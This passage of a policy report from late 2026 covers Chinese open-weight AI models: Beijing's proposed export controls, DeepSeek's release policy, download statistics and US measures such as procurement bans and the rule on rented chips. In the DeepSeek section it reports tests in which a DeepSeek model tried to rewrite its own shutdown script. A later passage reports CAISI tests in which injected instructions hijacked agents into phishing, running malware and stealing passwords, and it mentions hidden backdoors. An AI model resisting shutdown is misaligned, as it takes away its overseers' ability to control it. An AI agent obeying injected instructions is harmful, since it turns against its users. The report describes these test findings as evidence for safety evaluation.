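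On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, exempts online services and anything already public, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

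GLM-5.3 is covered by the exemption for public technology, but a later model with similar skills might not be if officials treated its first publication as an export. The proposal didn't stop all releases. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the public comment period, which ran until 15 November. The company says it cut hacking data before publishing the model, and a company that expected such a rule would have good reason to do so.

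#### DeepSeek's own limits

Companies may hold back models before the government requires it. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that on 3 December DeepSeek published a policy with separate approvals for offering a model through its online service and for publishing its weights. DeepSeek will compare each model with the best open and closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

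- If a model is weaker than the strongest open model in an area, DeepSeek can publish it under standard procedures.
- If it equals or beats the strongest open model but not the leading closed ones, DeepSeek must reduce the risks, test the model without its outer safeguards and consider releasing it in stages. Its ethics committee must also approve.
- If it reaches the level of the leading closed models, DeepSeek may publish the weights only after an analysis shows a margin of safety below critical thresholds.

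The test without safeguards matters because downloaded weights don't come with the provider's filters. About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 percent of tests with the provider's filters on and 40 percent with them off.

DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, but under this policy it becomes more likely to withhold a model as it catches up with American companies. The policy relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits, so outsiders can't predict which model DeepSeek would withhold first.

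### How widely people use Chinese open models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the most detailed count, covering about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand campaign for stronger American open models, so a large Chinese lead helps their case, but much of their data is public. AsiaOne gives a more recent ranking from the marketplace OpenRouter.

| Measure | Result | Main limits |
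|---|---|---|
| Total downloads by March 2026 | China 1.15 billion, US 723 million, Europe 163 million | Automated tests download small models again and again, while a company can download once and serve millions |
| New fine-tuned or adapted versions, February 2026 | 70 percent started from Chinese models | Leaves out versions that companies keep private |
| Tokens from open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 73 percent came from Chinese models | Includes only the ten most used open models each month |
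| Tokens from all models on OpenRouter, October 2026 | The three most used models were Chinese | Leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic |

Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 942 million downloads of Chinese models, or 82 percent. About three quarters of all the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. China's lead in downloads therefore comes mostly from small models, which people can run cheaply, and very large models such as Kimi K3 contribute little to it. Among models above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47 percent of downloads.

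To compare models of different ages and sizes fairly, Lambert and Brand calculate

relative adoption = a model's downloads after t days / downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class after t days

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout. Developers evidently still adopt an American open model quickly when a good one comes in the size they want.

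Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit highlights China's open-source AI push* (2026) gives a much higher official figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. Growth since March can explain only part of the difference. If Qwen had kept adding 154 million downloads a month, as it did in February, Lambert and Brand's total would have reached about 2.4 billion by the end of October. The official figure may include other download sites, other kinds of models and copies that users have repackaged.

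Airbnb's customer service agent uses Qwen. The maker of the programming tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for some internal tasks. A US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

The British financial company Revolut has made Z.ai's GLM the default programming model for about 2,000 engineers, replacing assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its head of AI infrastructure told Chinese state media that this cut the cost of using AI by nearly 90 percent, according to 央视网's *中国开源模型在全球产业端加速落地* (2026). The saving may be real, but Revolut may not be typical, since the conference's organiser and Chinese reporters chose to publicise its case. Airbnb says its AI work still runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models".

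### Whether users become dependent on China

Some American officials and commentators fear that China is using cheap models to make foreign companies dependent on it. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the models with Huawei's telecoms equipment. On this view, Chinese companies give away the weights, sell the products around them and profit from customers who can't easily leave.

The comparison with telecoms equipment works best for customers who use a service in China, since the provider receives their data and can raise prices or cut them off. A company that runs downloaded weights on American servers avoids these risks. It also doesn't need the developer to keep the model working, whereas a telecoms company needs spare parts and repairs from its supplier. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved providers based in the United States, so American companies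 are paid to host them. A developer with a licence like Kimi K3's may still collect a fee from large hosts.

#### Censorship and hidden flaws

Running a model in America doesn't remove what its developer trained into it. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. This matters a great deal to a school or a news organisation, though hardly at all to an Airbnb guest who wants a refund. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency, says it "substantially retrained" Qwen for accuracy and neutrality and runs it on its own systems. Smaller companies may not have the money or expertise to do that. Because so many new models are built on Chinese ones, a bias can also reach people who don't know which model theirs was built on.

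CAISI also tested whether attackers could hijack an AI agent by hiding malicious instructions in the material it reads. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents using leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. Running the model on an American server does not prevent such attacks, because the agent acts inside the customer's own systems.

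These results are more than a year old, and weaker safety training is enough to explain them. A deliberate backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it meets a secret signal, would be a different problem. Audits don't reliably detect tampering, so a customer who finds nothing in testing can't rule one out. The practical defence against both problems is to give the agent as little access as possible.

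#### Future updates and the cost of switching

Beijing can't take back published weights, but it can stop the next version from coming out. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* advises companies not to assume that every future Chinese model will be downloadable, and to keep a backup provider.

A company that lost access to new Chinese releases would at first fall back by only about three months of progress, because in early December 2026 the best Chinese open model was about three months behind closed models and the best American one about six. It could keep using its old Chinese model until a better one arrived. The loss might grow later, because American developers of open models also learn from Chinese ones.

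Some customers can switch models quickly. Meta's models produced 37 percent of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025, but by August none of them was among the ten most used. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash went from nothing to 27 percent within about a month of its release. Developers can change models easily on OpenRouter, however, so these figures overstate how easily most companies can switch.

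People who fine-tune models are slower to switch. Meta's share of new adapted versions fell from 44 percent in August 2024 to 11 percent in February 2026, but those figures don't include old versions that companies still use. A company that has adapted Qwen to its own work has to retrain and test any replacement. Suppose this costs $100,000 and the new model costs $5,000 a month more to run. Leaving Qwen would then cost $160,000 in the first year. Airbnb would barely notice that expense, but a small startup might not be able to afford it.

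Dependence is more likely in countries with few engineers and little computing power. The chief executive of the Chinese company ModelBest (面壁智能) told CCTV.com (央视网) that the company is helping to build a national language model for Laos and is responsible for training it. He argues that open models spare such countries from training a huge model from scratch. Even if Laos keeps the finished weights, it may need ModelBest for each new version unless its own engineers learn to do the training.

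## What restrictions on open models could achieve

As of early December 2026, no federal law stops an American company from downloading a Chinese open-weight model and building a product on it. The government has put some narrower measures into force and is considering others.

| Measure | Status | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion in November | Companies that use them |
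| Entity List | In force, and includes Zhipu (Z.ai) | Anyone sending controlled technology to a listed company |
| Order against DeepSeek | In force since October | Federal civilian agencies |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Introduced in the House on 1 October | Federal agencies and their software suppliers |
| Section 1651 of the defence bill | In the version approved by a Senate committee | The Defense Department and its suppliers |
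| Rule on remote access to chips | In force since 19 November | Chip exporters and data centres abroad |

To compare these measures, suppose a small company in Ohio sells software for searching repair manuals. The company downloaded GLM-5.3, fine-tuned it on thousands of manuals and runs it on rented servers in Virginia. Most of its customers are factories, but two federal agencies and an Army depot also use the software.

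### Why export controls lose their hold on published weights

Export controls depend on an exporter, who must apply for a licence to send a controlled product abroad. The government can refuse the licence or prosecute an exporter who doesn't apply for one. This can work for a closed model, because one company holds the weights and knows its customers. Once the weights are public, someone abroad can copy them from a server outside the United States without dealing with any American company. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

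A more basic problem is that export controls cover American technology going abroad, whereas the Ohio company brought in a Chinese model, GLM-5.3. A control on exporting open weights would therefore restrict American developers such as Amazon and Nvidia. Lambert and Xu warn that this could push other countries towards Chinese models.

The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 avoided this by exempting published weights. It covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). The law firm Perkins Coie notes that the rule also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open model. Each better open model could therefore have freed some closed models from control, and if open models had caught up completely, the rule would have had little left to control.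 The government formally withdrew it in November 2026.

The remaining opportunities to restrict open models come mostly before publication, when a developer still needs things that American companies sell: chips and, if it wants to distil a closed model, access to that model. After the government lifted its June restrictions on Anthropic's models, it went back to letting companies decide whom to serve. The Atlantic Council thinks this approach is already showing weaknesses. It cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, although the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely to have ties to the Chinese army.

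Restrictions could also target hosting companies after a model is published, because most customers can't run the largest models themselves. If the government made American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, those models could become hard to rent in the United States. Liability would have much less effect on customers who own their machines or rent from a host abroad.

A law that required a licence to publish weights might also violate the American constitution's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any licensing system include the protections that speech would require, whatever the courts decide.

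### Telling the public which models a company uses

Disclosure is the mildest measure. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne on 20 November. The three people who described the plan to Reuters saw it as a way to discourage use of these models without angering industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

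The Ohio company would have to post a notice, which costs almost nothing. It might still lose some customers over the notice, and a competitor could point the notice out to the rest. Airbnb would have more to lose, because millions of people know its name and few of them know what an open-weight model is.

Saying only that a company "uses Chinese AI" could also mislead people, because the phrase would cover both a company that sends customer records to a service in China and one that runs downloaded weights in Virginia. Fedasiuk's proposed label would be more informative because it would also show where a company processes data. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, welcomed the plan and pointed out that some risks remain even when a company runs the model on its own machines.

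Disclosure also depends on companies knowing which models they use. A factory that buys the Ohio company's software may pass the software's answers to another program, whose maker doesn't know they came from GLM. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated the use of Chinese models together with Moolenaar's committee, stresses that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Requiring every supplier to tell its business customers which base model it uses would work better, but would add paperwork for thousands of companies.

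### What the Entity List can and cannot stop

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. It doesn't forbid Americans to use what those organisations make. In July 2026, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the administration, angry about distillation, seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the list. By mid-October it had not added any over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

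Zhipu shows how little a listing may achieve. The Commerce Department put it on the list in January 2025, and 19 months later the company published GLM-5.3. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the government's standards institute called this the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. The listing didn't stop Zhipu from training a strong model or from giving the weights to Americans, though the company might have done even better without it.

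The Ohio company can therefore keep using GLM-5.3, as long as it sends Zhipu nothing that needs a licence. Downloading a public file doesn't break that rule. If the company wanted to give Zhipu's engineers unpublished software, it would need to consult a lawyer first.

The Treasury's sanctions, which Scott Bessent threatened to use, can be much harsher, because they can bar Americans from doing any business with a company. If Moonshot AI were sanctioned, an American host that owes it a share of revenue under the Kimi K3 licence might have to stop paying or stop hosting the model. The Ohio company pays Zhipu nothing, so it has less to fear from sanctions, though its bank and customers might still worry.

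### Keeping Chinese models out of government

The government has the most control over its own purchases. On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The order as described there covers only DeepSeek, so the two agencies in the example can keep the Ohio company's software.

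Moolenaar has wanted a wider ban since June 2025. His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), would give a council that oversees the security of federal purchases 60 days to list all AI developed by foreign adversaries. Congress had not passed the bill when the order against DeepSeek came out.

The China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670, goes further in one respect. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced it on 1 October 2026. By Zhou's account, it would bar federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern" and from buying software that relies on those models. Agencies would have to remove such software from their systems. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write the rules, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. If Congress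 doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Under this bill, the Ohio company would lose both agencies unless it changed models. Suppose changing would cost $160,000 in the first year, as in the earlier example of a company leaving Qwen. If the agencies bring in $60,000 of profit a year, the company will probably give them up and stay with GLM-5.3. If they bring in $400,000, it will change models. It may then use the American model for its factories too, because maintaining two versions of the software costs money. A rule about government purchases can thus affect the private market. Zhou expects some companies that serve federal agencies or regulated industries to use fewer Chinese models even without a general ban.

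#### Section 1651 and derivative models

Section 1651 of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill is stricter. It would require the Defense Department to prohibit buying, deploying or using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and MiniMax. By 15 October the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate bill and the full House had passed its own version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers must agree on one text before section 1651 can become law.

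Zhou reports that the section also covers "derivative models", whose weights, parameters or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model. He says they can be made by fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory) or merging (combining the weights of several models).

The Ohio company's model is a fine-tuned copy of GLM-5.3, so the Army depot could no longer use it, even under another name. Someone with both models' weights could easily confirm that one was copied from the other, because a little fine-tuning leaves most weights almost unchanged. Distillation leaves no such trace in the weights, and similar wording in the models' answers is weak evidence of it.

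The ban could also cover American models, depending on how much distillation makes a model "substantially derived" from a Chinese one. If the Pentagon decided that Inkling met that test because Thinking Machines trained it partly on data from Kimi K2.5, the ban would exclude an American alternative. If the Pentagon ignored such uses, a supplier could train a new model almost entirely on Chinese models' answers and sell it as American.

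According to Perkins Coie, the withdrawn 2025 rule controlled a closed model built on an open one only if the additional training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and 25 percent of the total training operations. For example, if a company added 4 × 10²⁵ operations to an open model trained with 8 × 10²⁵, the additional training would be a third of the total, and the rule would control the new model.

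A similar test for section 1651 could treat a model as new once its developer had done enough of the training. The Ohio company would fall far short of that threshold, but it would know that its model didn't count as new. However, extra training doesn't reliably remove a hidden flaw or political bias in the original model. The test also wouldn't work for distillation, because a developer can do all of the computing itself and still train on answers from someone else's model.

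### The November rule on rented chips

The newest measure aims to block Chinese companies' indirect access to the computing power needed to build AI models. American rules already restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to these companies, but they could rent the same chips in other countries. Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, supplies them with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

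The official text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, though its press release says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It works as follows:

1. Before shipping advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States, the exporter must find out who will use them. It needs a licence if it knows that the centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
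2. If a data centre takes on such a customer after it has received the chips, its owner or operator must get a licence.
3. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, or by about 17 February 2027, to go on serving them. Otherwise they may face restrictions on future chip exports.
4. Sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States. Exporters must report the exempt sales.

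The Republican congressman Michael Lawler had argued that controls on physical exports don't apply when a Chinese company only connects to a chip over the internet. The new rule avoids this legal difficulty by restricting the supply of chips to a data centre according to whom the centre serves. The House has passed Lawler's bill, which would extend the export-control law to remote access. A law would also last longer, because a future administration can withdraw a rule without Congress.

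Much of the work falls on chip exporters and on data-centre operators in Southeast Asia and Brazil, who must find out who owns their customers. The exemption for American cloud companies gives them an advantage over local competitors in the five countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) expects parts of the rule to have major implications for many industries.

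Pre-training Kimi K3 took about 15 million GPU-hours, according to the rough estimate given earlier, which assumed 30 trillion training tokens. About 7,000 chips could do this in 90 days. If a company rented a third of those chips abroad, lost them because of the rule and couldn't replace them, the run would take 135 days instead of 90. Nobody outside Moonshot AI knows how many chips it rents, so its actual loss could be much larger or close to zero.

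The rule can fail in several ways. A Chinese company could hide behind a local owner, or rent smaller amounts from several data centres. A pre-training run is hard to split up because its chips have to exchange results constantly, but a company could more easily spread out its experiments, practice tasks for agents and service to customers. The rule also exempts commercial systems that recommend products and videos, so a company could say it needs chips for recommendations and then use them to train a language model. Officials will judge licence applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how many they approve.

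Nothing changes at first for the Ohio company, because it already has the weights and its servers are in Virginia. If the rule works, the next GLM will come out later or be weaker than it otherwise would.

### Building stronger American open models

The other approach is to give customers a better choice. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, encouraged open models. It proposed giving startups and researchers easier access to computing power and helping smaller businesses adopt open models. Two weeks later, Kratsios recalled that Washington had been debating a ban on open weights only a year before, and suggested that the administration opposed export controls on them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

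That August, Lambert began the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models. In his reading list, he summarises its argument that the United States needs to invest in open models for basic research and innovation as Chinese competition grows. Congress took up part of this idea in September 2026, when it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

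Even the congressional investigators who compare Chinese models to Huawei's equipment made building an American alternative their first recommendation. They found that the United States had no competitive open-weight model at the price and performance customers want. Their report came out on 20 November, eleven days before Amazon released Ergo.

Customers can now choose from several American models. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron series, and Meta has returned with an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer. The startup Reflection AI released its first model, Beam, in October. According to Zhou, it has 501 billion parameters, with 23 billion active at a time. If it were stored as compactly as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, it would take up about 280 gigabytes and fit on four 80-gigabyte chips. If Beam were also good enough at finding the right page in a repair manual, the Ohio company could use it instead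 of K3. At $2 an hour per chip, that would cost about $70,000 a year, compared with $350,000 for K3.

Ergo is larger and stronger, though still about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Many customers won't notice the difference, particularly if they fine-tune the model for one task.

However, the supply depends on a few companies' plans. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection and was reportedly considering either a larger stake or hiring its core team, according to Zhou. If Nvidia hired the team, Reflection might never produce another model like Beam. Public money could make the supply more reliable. Congress had to provide $5 billion to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks. By the rough estimates given earlier, pre-training a model like Kimi K3 may cost $50 million. Even if research, staff and failed runs made the whole project ten times as expensive, $5 billion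 would pay for ten such models.

American open models address dependence on China, censorship and the fear of hidden tampering. They don't prevent misuse by criminals, who can remove the safeguards from both Ergo and GLM-5.3. Much stronger American models could even help attackers. People who mainly fear misuse therefore have little reason to support this policy, though it is probably better than a ban for those more worried about dependence.

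### Lambert's forecast of a clash

In July 2026 Lambert published a post titled *6 months to live for open models*, a period that ends in January 2027. He summarises it in his reading list as an argument that vague federal oversight, or "vibe regulation", was leading to a clash over frontier open models, a ban on them, or both.

The most direct evidence came a few weeks later and went against Lambert. The administration had prepared guidelines for reviewing the safety of new frontier models, and American open-weight models were reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). But the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and the review was supposed to be voluntary. His complaint about vagueness therefore still applied, even though the result favoured open models.

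By early December there was no ban, and Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Amazon had all published large models since the forecast. A clash has begun over Chinese models, with the order against DeepSeek, the bills in Congress and the House report, but these measures target China rather than openness and are much narrower than the ban Lambert feared.

But his forecast hasn't been fully tested, because no American company has yet tried to publish weights at the frontier. The strongest American open model is about six months behind the best closed ones. The administration may be relaxed about open models only because the American ones aren't the most dangerous available. If a company wanted to publish a model as good at hacking as the best closed ones, officials might reconsider the exemption.

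### How the lag changes the value of each measure

A restriction on an American closed model is useful only until people can download an equivalent. If the government had restricted Claude Fable 5.1 on the day it came out, the restriction would have been useful for at most 64 days, until Kimi K3.1 Pro offered similar general ability. An eight-month lag would have extended that to eight months. In some tests, open models have taken longer to catch up in hacking than in general ability, so a restriction aimed at hacking might stay useful for longer.

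The rule on rented chips is meant to lengthen the lag. In the earlier example, defenders needed six months to find a software flaw, fix it and install the repair, but the lag was only four and a half months. A further delay of 45 days would give them the time they need. It would not help them if the lag were already eight months, or if they didn't use the extra time. The rule is therefore most valuable when open models are close behind the frontier and defenders are nearly ready.

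The effects of procurement bans and disclosure rules depend more on the gap between Chinese and American open models. If a federal agency can use a closed American service, a ban on Chinese models raises its costs but doesn't leave it with a less capable model. An agency that must run the model on its own machines would, in December 2026, have to use an American open model about three months behind the best Chinese one. If American developers closed that gap, both measures would burden customers very little, but they would also be less necessary. If the gap grew to a year, more companies would accept having to post a notice on their website so they could keep using the better Chinese model.

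### What a national rule leaves untouched

American rules have little effect on users outside the United States who do not need an American supplier. Within days of the June order against Anthropic, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, Lawfare reports. Revolut, in London, can give its engineers GLM regardless of what Congress decides about federal purchases. If the US government also banned private use, American companies would have to buy more expensive models while their foreign competitors would not.

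Restrictions would affect criminals even less. The man suspected of breaking into South Korean banks appears to live in Guangdong and used a DeepSeek model, so an American ban on DeepSeek would not have stopped him. Tech Policy Press quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who thinks a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers.

The same article nevertheless argues that safety reviews can't be enforced unless a government can restrict a model that fails. It adds that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, so it is unreasonable to excuse open developers from building any. An article in Just Security proposes choosing how to release each model according to its risk, because attempts to keep public information from particular people would probably fail. This approach makes sense for Amazon or Reflection, because an American reviewer could question them before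 they publish a model.

Washington cannot require the same of Z.ai or Moonshot AI. It can make their next models slower to build, refuse to buy them and fund alternatives, but the companies and Beijing decide whether to publish them. Beijing's draft export controls could therefore do more to stop the release of a future version of GLM-5.3 than any American measure. The House investigators recommend working with allies, which would help with chips and government purchases, but an agreement on which models are too dangerous to publish would also have to include China.
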